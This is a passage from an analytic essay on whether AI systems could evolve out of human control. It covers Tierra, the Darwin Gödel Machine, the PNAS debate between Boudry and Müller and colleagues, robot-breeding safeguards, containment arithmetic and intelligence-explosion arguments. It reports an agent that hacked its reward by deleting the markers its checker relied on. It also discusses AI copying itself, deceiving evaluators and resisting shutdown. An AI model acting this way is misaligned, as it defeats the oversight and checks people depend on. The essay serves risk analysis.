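Now suppose that perfect copies multiply s times as fast as defective ones. The original version keeps its place in the population only if s × e^(−uL) is greater than 1, which means

L < ln(s) / u

At an error rate of 0.001 per symbol and a tenfold advantage, the length limit is 2.303 / 0.001, or about 2,300 symbols. At that length only one copy in ten is perfect, which exactly cancels the tenfold advantage. In a longer program, errors accumulate faster than selection can remove them, and the original disappears among its mutants. A hundredfold advantage would only double the limit, to about 4,600, while a tenfold cut in the error rate would raise it to 23,000.

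Living cells need accurate copying to maintain long genomes. Boudry and Friederich put the raw error rate of DNA copying at about one in 100,000, which by Eigen's formula would limit a genome with a tenfold advantage to about 230,000 symbols. Proofreading and repair lower the rate in complex cells to one in ten billion or less, which raises the limit to at least 23 billion symbols, well above the roughly three billion in the human genome.

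Computers copy so accurately that Eigen's limit hardly constrains them. To stay within it, a 27-gigabyte model would need fewer than about one wrong byte in 12 billion, which ordinary error checking can achieve. The formula is also too strict for such a model because it counts every error as harmful, and a neural network usually tolerates small changes to its weights. Harris describes a related effect that biologists call the survival of the flattest. When mutation is common, a mediocre design that still works after many small changes can displace an excellent one that fails if anything in it changes. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect.

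Accidental errors are therefore likely to be too rare to drive much evolution in machines. But Eigen's calculation does not apply to deliberate changes, because a program that edits its own code can alter a thousand symbols at once, test the result and discard it if it fails.

### Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine

In 1991 the ecologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a simulated computer populated by programs that copied themselves. He wrote the first program, which was 80 instructions long, and introduced random changes into the copies. The programs competed for memory and processor time, and a routine called the reaper deleted old and faulty ones. Ray set no goal for them. Parasites that nobody had written soon appeared. These programs were 45 instructions long, lacked a copying routine and reproduced by running a neighbour's. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*,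 an article in The Brighter Side of News, reports that hosts then evolved resistance to the parasites, hyperparasites emerged that exploited the parasites, and cooperative programs appeared, which cheats then invaded.

Tierra meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, and its parasites had neither intelligence nor intentions. Tierra is weaker evidence that evolution makes programs more capable. The programs that copied themselves quickly did best, and a short program is quick to copy, so much of what evolved was smaller rather than more capable. Complex functions did evolve in Avida, a later simulation, but its researchers rewarded programs for solving logic problems.

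The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves through deliberate changes to its code instead of random errors. It is named after the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. No one has built a practical one. In *Darwin Godel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped the proof and tested each change instead. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and repair software. It picks a parent from the archive, has the parent modify its own code, and tests the new agent on sets of programming problems. Working agents join the archive and can become parents themselves. The underlying language model stays the same. SWE-bench is a collection of real software faults, and the share of them that the best agent solved rose from 20% to 50% over one series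 of rounds.

People chose those tests and wrote the routines that select parents and maintain the archive, and the agents could not alter those routines. Later systems have loosened part of this arrangement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by its whole line of descendants. This matches a result in Harris's model, where a program's long-run success depends less on its own fitness than on its ability to design successful descendants. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

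### The dispute since 2023

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, began the current argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions: there are many of them, they differ in fitness, and developers keep and copy some features more than others. He expected companies and governments to adopt whatever agents beat their rivals, and expected those agents to be deceptive and power-seeking. Altruism evolves among animals mainly where it helps relatives or is returned, and he doubted that either condition would hold for AIs far more capable than people. He uses "selfish" without implying a motive, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the word to any trait that expands the influence of AIs at human expense. An AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors therefore counts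 as selfish.

Boudry and Friederich replied that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this conclusion, because selective breeding also meets them. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders removed the aggressive animals. A species is domesticated when people control its reproduction, and by that standard AI is domesticated. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild with copies of itself. In their view, Hendrycks starts from the broad meaning of natural selection but draws a conclusion that holds only for the narrow one, in which nobody chooses what reproduces. They add that domesticated does not mean safe, since an army could breed AI systems to kill.

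In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on machine evolution in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, describes two kinds. In a breeder scenario, humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment that no human controls, and cheating, parasitism and deception reliably follow, as they did in Tierra.

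Müller and his co-authors also reject the idea that danger begins with human-level intelligence. Their example, reported by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, is the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals although it has no intelligence. They consider the ability to evolve towards greater complexity a more important milestone than matching the human mind. This part of their argument is sound, but it shows only that a simple replicator can do harm. Rabies acquired its effect on mammals through a very long history of infecting them, and no AI system has had such a history.

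Boudry set out his answer for general readers in May, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). In July, PNAS published his short commentary *Domesticated, not feral*, which condenses a longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (the title refers to the sorcerer's apprentice). He agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat but denies that it is close.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) first appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They then argue that human breeders can judge a complex AI only by its outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find, and that deception gives an AI leverage over people that could help it begin to replicate. Finally, they say that AI systems have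 already copied themselves in experiments, though they concede that this is not yet a consequence of evolution.

Boudry continued the exchange in *What Does AI Want?*, where he objects that precaution also has victims. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, kept people burning coal and breathing the smoke. He allows an exception for truly catastrophic and irreversible risks. In any case, the precautionary principle is a rule for acting under uncertainty and provides no evidence about how close the ecosystem scenario is.

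Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, tried to make that question measurable. Writing in PNAS a week after the reply, they argued that regulators cannot enforce the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios until somebody specifies how to detect the change from one to the other. They would assess five properties of an AI system together with the software around it:

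- whether it can replicate or start new instances on its own;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in a form that others can inherit;
- whether it has a means of variation, such as rewriting or retraining itself;
- what rewards, tests or market pressures select among the variants;
- how much access it has to the outside world.

They want release decisions to depend on explicit limits, and developers to keep records of descent. Their list of properties is a good checklist, but they don't give numbers for how much of each would be too much.

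### Many selectors

Part of the disagreement concerns models whose weights anyone can download. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say the comparison to breeding no longer applies to these models, because users, hobbyists and competitors can easily copy and modify them. A firm that selects for docility cannot stop a later platform from selecting for virality or for evading filters. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops without a central plan, and an AI bred for a bad purpose is still the product of human intentions. He adds that selectors with different tastes should pull AIs in different directions, as dog owners did with dogs.

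The Price equation, which Harris uses to derive Fisher's theorem, helps to settle this. It gives the change in the average value of any trait z when w is the number of offspring:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w + average change between parent and offspring

The first term is positive whenever individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, whatever the reason. Nothing in it depends on whether anybody wanted the trait to spread. Suppose that 10% of the copies of some assistant flatter their users, and that people pass on a flattering copy 1.1 times as often as a plain one. The odds of flattery start at 1 to 9 and grow by a factor of 1.1 in each round, so they reach evens after

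ln(9) / ln(1.1) ≈ 23 rounds

Each person only chose the assistant that seemed more pleasant, but together their choices have filled the population with flattering assistants. Darwin called this unconscious selection, and Boudry and Friederich themselves mention it as the middle ground between deliberate breeding and natural selection.

Boudry is right that selection by many people is not blind. But their varied tastes offer less protection than he suggests, because they cancel out only the traits on which people disagree. If persuasiveness or persistence helps a model spread among almost all of them, that trait will increase everywhere. Boudry and Friederich define domestication by the breeder's power over reproduction, such as the power to refuse to breed a dangerous dog. Open weights remove that power, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of strangers have saved.

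### Selecting for ability

Farmers bred cows for milk and maize for large cobs, traits that don't help either species escape human control. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, which, as Müller and his co-authors point out, is what allows humans to control other species. Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Decades of selection have made them far stronger than any grandmaster, but no harder to switch off. He argues that a desire to dominate doesn't arrive with intelligence, and that either somebody has to program it or thousands of generations of blind selection have to produce it.

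The two sides are talking about different things. Chess programs show that ability can grow without any inclination to resist control. But a chess program can act only on a chessboard, so getting better at chess doesn't help it escape. Programming skill can help an agent escape, because breaking into a computer, moving files and setting up software are ordinary programming tasks. Developers select strongly for agents that do these tasks well. Selection for ability therefore weakens one safeguard, the machine's incompetence, even if it doesn't change the machine's inclination.

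Whether selection also affects inclination depends largely on what the selectors can see. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out deceptive systems. They call it circular to suppose that an AI would hide its selfishness from the selectors, since it would already have to be selfish to do so. Harris's model avoids this circularity because it doesn't include motives. If an AI's reproductive success is the sum of its real ability and its success in misleading evaluators, selection increases both. An agent that solves 55 problems but leaves its evaluator believing it solved 70 will replace an honest one that solves 60, even if it has no wish to survive and merely has a habit of overstating its results.

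Boudry replies that companies retrain models when they catch them deceiving people, and he cites the rising scores of successive models on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits what people want. This is evidence of domestication, but a model's score can rise because it behaves better or only because it does better on the test. He is also comfortable judging AI by its outward behaviour, because breeders worked that way for thousands of years without knowing about genes. But he and Friederich note in their paper that breeders sometimes produced poisonous crops this way, as often happened with potatoes. Tests of behaviour can also miss rare failures. A model that fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of passing all of 1,000 tests, and would then fail about 1,000 times in ten million uses.

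Harris suggests tying reproduction to performance on a well-defined task instead of human judgment. This helps only if the agents cannot tamper with the test. In one experiment, Zhang and her colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. One descendant earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect these false claims.

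*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that generate several variants of themselves and keep the one that an evaluator rates highest. If the evaluator measures the wrong thing, generating more variants only brings the population to the wrong behaviour sooner, while the measured scores keep improving. Natural selection acting on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, but this may be slow.

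### How close current methods are

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say some current techniques are edging closer to the ecosystem scenario, and single out the Darwin Gödel Machine. Boudry objects that benchmarks set by people determine which of its agents survive, and the original paper supports him. Comparing it with the systems already described shows which ingredients each one has.

| System | What starts a new copy | Do copies inherit differences? | What decides which copies multiply |
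|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer worm | The worm itself | No | Which computers lack the repair |
| Tierra | The programs themselves | Yes | Competition for memory and processor time |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A fixed outer program | Yes | Coding tests that people chose |
| Language models in the 2026 self-copying tests | The model, in a test that researchers set up | No, the weights are the same | Whether the model can break into the next test machine |

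Only Tierra combines all the ingredients, and its programs cannot act outside their simulated computer. Müller and his co-authors cite the self-copying tests by Air and colleagues as evidence that the danger is near, and call the copying unauthorised. But the tests were staged, and the copies did not differ from the original. Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, an agent that refines its prompt, skills and memory while it works. That is learning by a single machine, and it would become evolution only if the refined versions multiplied at different rates.

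On this evidence, AI development, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, is still in the breeder scenario. According to The Brighter Side of News, the PNAS paper acknowledges that self-improving systems remain largely in sandboxes, that known agents cannot fully replicate themselves, and that breeding is less likely than open competition to end in catastrophe. But the missing step is smaller than Boudry's comparison with wild viruses suggests. Researchers have already built agents that pass on rewritten code, and others have shown that models can copy themselves to new machines. A system that did both on unmonitored computers would meet Lewontin's conditions without any further discovery.

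Such a system might adapt much faster than Tierra did. Lo and Zhao compare Darwinian evolution with Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents learned, and agent-directed evolution, in which agents also search for their own improvements. Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long if well-adapted individuals are rare at the start, because their descendants need time to spread. Inherited learning removes that delay. When learning is effective enough, agents that direct their own search adapt fastest. In the most favourable case, the gain in speed grows roughly as 2 ln(n), where n is the number of variants each agent tries, so trying 100 variants instead of 10 doubles the gain. On hard problems the gain levels off.

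Sharing improvements between lineages has a similar effect. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when developers borrow freely from one another, because lines of descent become tangled. Bacteria are a counterexample. They constantly exchange genes across lineages, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that this spreads antibiotic resistance without each lineage having to wait for the right mutation.

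Boudry's better argument is that an AI that plans its own successors is not undergoing blind selection, so it need not acquire the selfishness that blind selection produces. The danger would then come from the machine's design process rather than from evolution, and people might be no better at controlling that process.

The two camps also disagree about time. Boudry writes that a machine would need millions of rounds of selection to acquire an animal's drive for self-preservation. A million generations would take 114 years at one an hour but just under two years at one a minute, so his figure is reassuring only if generations are long. Large language models take a long time to train, but prompts, memories and small programs, the parts that agents already rewrite, take seconds to copy.

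There is little dispute left about AIs that reproduce without supervision. Boudry and Friederich accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's conclusion, that if AIs reproduced on their own and competed for computing time and money over many generations, they would probably come to resist being switched off. In *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book*, a biologist recalls the computing pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy trying to convince him that computers would evolve to succeed humans, and answers that this cannot happen until computers replicate entirely without human help. This is true of the evolutionary route to disaster, but not of Good's intelligence explosion. Both sides of the PNAS exchange also expect that imperfect attempts to wipe out self-replicating machines would favour the ones that evade them, and Boudry supports his opponents' proposal to ban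 the release of self-replicating agents. He thinks somebody could plausibly release one eventually, by accident or on purpose, but doubts that it would end humanity.

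## Keeping control of machine reproduction

In step 3 of the extinction argument, people lose control of how machines reproduce. Researchers who want to breed robots have done much of the detailed thinking about how to keep that control. In 2021 Eiben and colleagues (a computer scientist, an ecologist and two philosophers) described what could go wrong with robot breeding and proposed safeguards. They admitted that the worry might seem far-fetched, but thought that anyone who waited for the problems to appear would probably start too late.

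### How a robot has offspring

Each robot in a breeding programme has a genotype, a digital specification that does the job of DNA. It lists the body parts to print, the number and position of ready-made components such as motors and sensors, and the properties of the control software. Reproduction takes two steps. First, a program writes a new genotype, either by randomly mixing those of two parents or by making random changes to one. Machines then build the robot that the genotype describes, called the phenotype in biology. A 3D printer makes the body parts, an industrial arm attaches components from a store, and the finished robot receives its software. Robots that do their task well are more likely to become parents.

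In von Neumann's terms, the genotype is the tape, and the constructor is a separate machine that belongs to the experimenters. A robot of this kind cannot reproduce on its own, and most of the safeguards depend on that.

Eiben and colleagues call the method second-order engineering. Engineers design a process that designs robots, which gives them less influence over the result than designing a robot directly. They choose the components, the kinds of mutation and the measure of success, but they can't check a design that doesn't exist yet. *Practical hardware for evolvable robots* (2023) notes that engineers usually choose hardware to meet fixed requirements, whereas here their choice of hardware limits what can evolve. For example, the robots can't evolve to have a stronger motor than the strongest one supplied.

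Evolution often turns existing features to new purposes, so even a weak one may gain an unexpected use. Digital Trends' *Evolving, self-replicating robots are here* (2021) gives an example from NASA, where an evolutionary program designed a satellite component that looked like a bent paper clip. It worked better than any human design, and the engineers could not understand it.

### Multiplication, maladaptation and domination

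One of the three risks that Eiben and colleagues name is multiplication, in which robots reproduce so fast that they use up space, energy or raw materials. The paper compares this to a plague of locusts, in which no single insect is dangerous but the swarm can strip a whole region's crops and cause a famine.

Maladaptation can happen because selection favours any behaviour that gets the task done. Robots might take houses apart for the stones or cut up car tyres for the rubber, and in the worst case they might injure people who got in their way. The term is slightly misleading, because such robots would be well adapted to a measure of success that left out what people care about. A single robot that learns by trial and error could go wrong in the same way without reproducing.

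Domination would happen more gently. Robots might become better than people at judging situations, or just steadier, and begin to arrange human life as a parent arranges a child's. Nobody would have to be hurt, but people would lose some of their freedom to decide. Butler forecast something similar in 1863. Limiting the number of robots would do little to prevent this, because people might welcome it.

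The paper's most important claim is that serious harm would not require human-level intelligence, let alone the superintelligence that many people dismiss as implausible. Eiben and colleagues think animal-level intelligence could be enough, because robots have bodies that can do damage and might cooperate in large numbers, as ants and wasps do to achieve what no individual could. This is a sound objection to using intelligence as the measure of danger. But locusts also eat plants that grow almost everywhere, and they lay their own eggs. A robot swarm that gets its motors from a factory has neither advantage, however well its members cooperate. The locust comparison therefore applies only to robots with much greater closure than any that exist.

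### The robot birth clinic

The main safeguard is to keep reproduction in one place, which Nitschke and Eiben call a birth clinic in *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution*. They would forbid robots from reproducing anywhere else, for example by mechanical versions of laying eggs or dividing like cells. Staff at the clinic could count the robots, limit how many are built each day and test each one before release. Closing the clinic would act as a kill switch by stopping the robots' evolution.

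This gives up something researchers in the field once wanted. Nitschke and Eiben recall a 2012 list by Eiben and others of the properties of fully physical evolution. One was that no central manager decides which robots reproduce and which survive. Under the later proposal, robots might still choose their mates, but people would control the construction of new robots.

Central control also solves a problem of numbers. *Embodied artificial evolution*, an earlier paper on which Eiben worked, points out that a simulation can simply fix the size of its population, whereas a population of real robots may die out or explode. Suppose 100 robots each leave 1.05 surviving offspring on average. After 50 generations there will be about 1,150 of them, but if the average is 0.95 there will be about 8. A birth clinic avoids this sensitivity. If it builds b robots a day and each lasts L days, then

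population = b × L

Five robots a day that last 200 days each can never add up to more than 1,000, whatever the robots do.

Using the kill switch to close the centre sets b to zero in the formula, but the robots already at work continue until they wear out or somebody stops them one by one. Čapek's play *R.U.R.* shows the same problem. The secret formula for making robots was a single point of control over their reproduction, and its loss brought them to the verge of extinction, but by then they had already killed nearly every human being.

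Eiben and colleagues think it very unlikely, but conceivable, that robots would reproduce outside the centre. As a second barrier, they suggest making every robot depend on an ingredient to function, and controlling the supply. This would work better than Čapek's formula, because a formula is information and a single leak is enough to lose control of it for good. A physical ingredient runs out, so the robots have to come back for more.

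They consider it more realistic that robots would escape control by no longer reporting what they do, and propose a compulsory data recorder, like the flight recorder in an aeroplane. The recorded data could also be used in simulations to give early warning of how the population might develop. Present methods cannot accurately predict how robots will evolve in a changing environment, and future methods may not either, but the simulations could still be useful, just as weather and epidemic forecasts are useful without being right in every detail.

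Engineers could also give the robots safe goals, for example ones that don't include reproducing independently. But mutation can alter a robot's goals as easily as it can alter its wheels, so Eiben and colleagues want staff to check that every new robot still has its ancestors' values. Staff could also examine a genotype before building the robot, and delete it if it failed a safety test.

All these measures assume that people will use them. Keepers might grow fond of robots that happened to evolve big eyes or appealing sounds, and give them extra energy, let them reproduce or refuse to switch them off. The robots would not need to plan this, because selection would favour whatever pleased their keepers. People might also come to regard an evolving population as a form of life and think it wrong to end it. Eiben and colleagues ask whether using the kill switch would be ethical.

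### What the breeding project built

The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, a collaboration between British and Dutch universities, set out to build a system of this kind. Machines would build each robot, which would then learn basic skills under supervision. Only robots that learned these skills could become parents. The project planned to run one population in simulation and another in hardware, with the same kind of genotype in both, so that a simulated robot could mate with a physical one. Simulation saves time, but robots that evolve only in simulation often fail in the real world, where surfaces are uneven and sensors give unclear readings.

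In 2021, according to Digital Trends, the project had a fabricator called RoboFab, with one 3D printer and an arm that attached and wired in the wheels, processors, sensors and motors. A program called the Ecosystem Manager selected which robots would mate and discarded designs that were impossible to build. Eiben and colleagues credit the project with building robots from genotypes without manual work. Joining the steps into a continuous cycle was harder. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol and one of the project's leaders, hoped to start the whole process running automatically within about a year. Nitschke and Eiben wrote that, as of 2022, real robots still did not seem able to reproduce and evolve. *Autonomous (re)production, learning and bio-inspired robotics workshop* (Tyrrell, Hart and colleagues, 2024), which Winfield and Eiben co-wrote, still presents design without human intervention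 as a possibility.

An older experiment went through more generations with simpler equipment. Smithsonian Magazine describes a "mother" robot that built small robots, picked the ones that moved best and passed their traits to the next batch, over ten generations and five experiments. The small robots never built robots themselves, so the mother built every new one.

Winfield gave two reasons not to fear an uprising. First, a fabricator on another planet would have a limited supply of motors, sensors and electronics, and these would fail over time, as would the fabricator. If it carried 1,000 motors and every robot needed four, there could never be more than 250 robots at once, and fewer as motors wore out. Second, he prefers central hardware because people can easily stop it. The limit on parts would not hold on Earth, where people can order more motors, but they would be close enough to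 switch the hardware off. On another planet, with nobody near the switch, control would depend on the limited supply of parts.

Both reasons would weaken if robots could gather materials and print their own electronics. Winfield says creating von Neumann's replicators by accident would be "a very bad idea". His colleague Matt Hale thought in 2021 that a fully autonomous system that evolves robots for a real task was several decades away. Eiben and colleagues expected the first robots that reproduce and evolve at least semi-autonomously to appear within a decade. That is an easier milestone, and people would still supply the parts.

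### Why partial containment can fail

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that people should act before machines can copy themselves and have to be suppressed. They propose restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection so that it works against deception and loss of control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports their view that human control of AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete". They reason that any weaker control selects for the ability to escape it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

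The effect is easy to calculate. In each generation, defenders remove a share d of the copies and every survivor then makes R new ones, so the population multiplies by

R × (1 − d)

Suppose R is 10 and the defenders remove 99% of ordinary copies but only 50% of a resistant variant. In each generation, the number of ordinary copies is multiplied by 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 and the number of resistant copies by 10 × 0.5 = 5, so the ratio of resistant to ordinary copies grows fiftyfold. If there are a million ordinary copies and one resistant copy at the start, the average numbers are as follows.

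| Generation | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,001 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 25 | 10,025 |
| 4 | 100 | 625 | 725 |
| 6 | 1 | 15,625 | 15,626 |
| 9 | 0 | 1,953,125 | 1,953,125 |

After four generations the total number of copies has fallen by more than 99.9%, and defenders who looked only at the total would think they had almost won. Five generations later there are nearly two million copies, and the method that worked well at first now removes only half of them.

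By the same formula, control need not be perfect. A population shrinks whenever R × (1 − d) is below 1, so d must exceed 1 − 1/R. With tenfold copying, defenders have to remove more than 90% of every variant. If they can slow copying to R = 1.5, removing just over a third is enough, and even the resistant variant in the example would die out. Demanding absolute control is still a reasonable precaution when nobody knows how fast the machines can copy themselves or what the next variant can evade.

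A resistant variant also has to appear in the first place. If each of N copies has a chance m of being resistant, the chance that at least one is resistant is

1 − (1 − m)^N

If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being resistant, the chance that at least one is resistant is about 1% with 10,000 copies and 63% with a million. With ten million, it is almost certain. In this example, the first round of removal has an even chance of eliminating a resistant copy if one appears. Acting while the population is small therefore usually works, even with imperfect tools.

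The risk of escape depends on the number of copies ever made, so a slow birth clinic has a great advantage. At five robots a day, it needs about five and a half years to build 10,000 robots and nearly 550 years to build a million. Two unrelated defences used together also help. If a copy needs a separate one-in-a-million change to escape each defence, only one copy in a trillion escapes both. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs together for the same reason.

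The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration, based on resistance arising by chance. A capable AI agent could instead search for a way past a defence and share it with vulnerable copies, which would then become resistant rather than die out.

Boudry expects an arms race with no final winner. Antivirus developers have dealt with computer viruses, some of which rewrite their own code, for decades without a catastrophe. This record shows that defenders can respond in time to viruses written by people, but it is weaker evidence that they could keep up with programs that invent new methods themselves. Boudry also doubts that anyone could eradicate such programs, noting that smallpox is the only human infectious disease people have eradicated.

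### From robots to software

A program needs no factory to copy itself, so the robot safeguards carry over unevenly.

| Safeguard | Robots that need a factory | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Central reproduction with a kill switch | Stops all new robots | Stops only copies on computers the operator controls |
| Essential ingredient | Motors and electronics from a store | Specialised chips, which the largest models need and small programs do not |
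| Screening | Every robot, before it leaves the centre | Official releases, but not copies made elsewhere |
| Data recorder | A device in every robot | Logs that the program cannot alter |
| Built-in values | Mutation may change them | Exact copies keep them, but retraining may remove them |

Exact copying is the only thing that makes software easier to control. A defence that works against one copy should work against all of them, as it did with the Slammer worm.

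In other respects software is harder to control. A robot's genotype is harmless until a factory builds the robot, which gives people time to examine it. A program doesn't have to be built, because the file that describes it is also the program a computer runs, so there is a pause for inspection only if somebody imposes one. To create that pause, Rana and Singh propose that developers run agents in closed test environments and not let them rent cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would also carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. Computers that check signatures would refuse to run an unapproved copy, which makes the signature a kind of essential ingredient. But a computer would still run the copy if its owner had turned off the check or never installed it.

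Such rules bind only the people who follow them. Müller and colleagues see a trade-off between how useful an AI system is and how well people can control it. An agent that can rent its own computers will finish some jobs sooner than one that has to ask permission, so a company under pressure from competitors has a reason to relax the rule.

People can become attached to software even when it has no cute features such as big eyes. When OpenAI withdrew its chatbot model GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a companion, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI made this commercial decision because people liked the model, which had not schemed to survive.

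Software safeguards are strongest before release. Rana and Singh want developers to decide in advance how to test whether a system still accepts shutdown in conditions unlike those of its training. If a system fails these tests, its developer can delete or retrain it while holding every copy, but not after strangers have copies.

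## From self-improvement to extinction

In steps 4 and 5 of the extinction argument, machines improve faster than people can respond, and humanity then dies out. This could happen through a population of self-copying machines. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion is more direct because it requires only one machine that can design a better one.

### Good's explosion

Good returned to the idea several times. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could set a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought it might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Good (1962) suspected that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because our ancestors spent only a small part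 of their evolutionary history in human form. Building one with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then be mostly a matter of money, and a baby Newton would cost only slightly more. People would teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

The best-known version of this argument is Good's, from the mid-1960s. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do better still. He concluded that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post, reprints the whole sentence. Leaving out the condition makes Good's warning sound optimistic,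 but Gizmodo omits it, and so does the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) in *The Singularity*, although he discusses control separately.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that an opponent would have to say which part is wrong. He distinguishes three levels:

- **AI** is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
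- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

He then argues that there will be AI within centuries, that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within further decades. He qualifies all three premises with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban.

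Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Some philosophers object that a simulated brain would not really think or understand. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, because a system that acts superintelligently will transform the world whether or not it is conscious. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

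The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation is not obviously extendible either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible. Language models are evidence for his view, because developers have repeatedly made better ones by scaling up and refining the methods behind earlier ones.

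The third premise uses Good's reasoning that a machine more intelligent than its designer can design something more intelligent than the designer could, and that the same is true of each successor. Chalmers calls the key assumption here the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more capable than the one before, the machines are a hundred times as capable as the first after 49 generations. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

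Chalmers also reformulates the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. This version requires only an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. The link could fail if a machine became superb at writing programs but no better at waging war or settling disputes. The explosion in its programming ability would then not directly threaten anyone.

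### What the growth rate depends on

A simple equation makes the disagreement easier to see. Let I be a machine's ability to do AI research, and suppose that

dI/dt = c × I^r

Here c sets the overall pace, and r measures how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. The results below assume that ability starts at 1 and c is 1 per year.

| r | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
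| 0 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 148 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 1,024 | infinite |
| 2 | infinite after one year | – |

No machine will become infinitely capable, so an infinite result means that growth must hit some limit the equation leaves out before that date. The table also shows that the dispute is hard to settle by observing early growth. After one year, ability is 2.6 if r is 0.9 and 2.9 if r is 1.1, a gap that few tests could detect. By the tenth year, the first prediction is still finite and the second is infinite.

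Some versions of the argument assume an r of 2. Chalmers quotes one by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles for every two years of work that the machines experience. A machine that runs twice as fast fits two years of work into one, so the doublings take

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Four years after machines match human designers, speed has doubled infinitely many times. Yudkowsky later withdrew the estimate.

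In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the growth rate into two parts:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve. If a machine does its own research, this effort rises in proportion to I. With constant recalcitrance, r is 1 and growth is exponential. In Bostrom's explosive case, recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which makes r equal to 2. If recalcitrance instead rose in proportion to I, r would be 0 and ability would grow linearly.

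The value of r also depends on the units. Chalmers points out that an argument that succeeds for one measure of intelligence will fail for its logarithm. Exponential growth in a measure, for example, is only linear growth in its logarithm. Claims about the speed of improvement therefore mean little without a specified measure of intelligence.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumptions about growth. He argues that sustained accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence, because most growth that starts out accelerating levels off. A 1960 model extrapolated the population trend and predicted an infinite population in 2026, but the actual figure is a little over eight billion. Defenders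 of the hypothesis reply that the world economy has accelerated over thousands of years, so further acceleration would continue an old pattern. However, the richest economies have grown at a fairly steady rate for more than a century.

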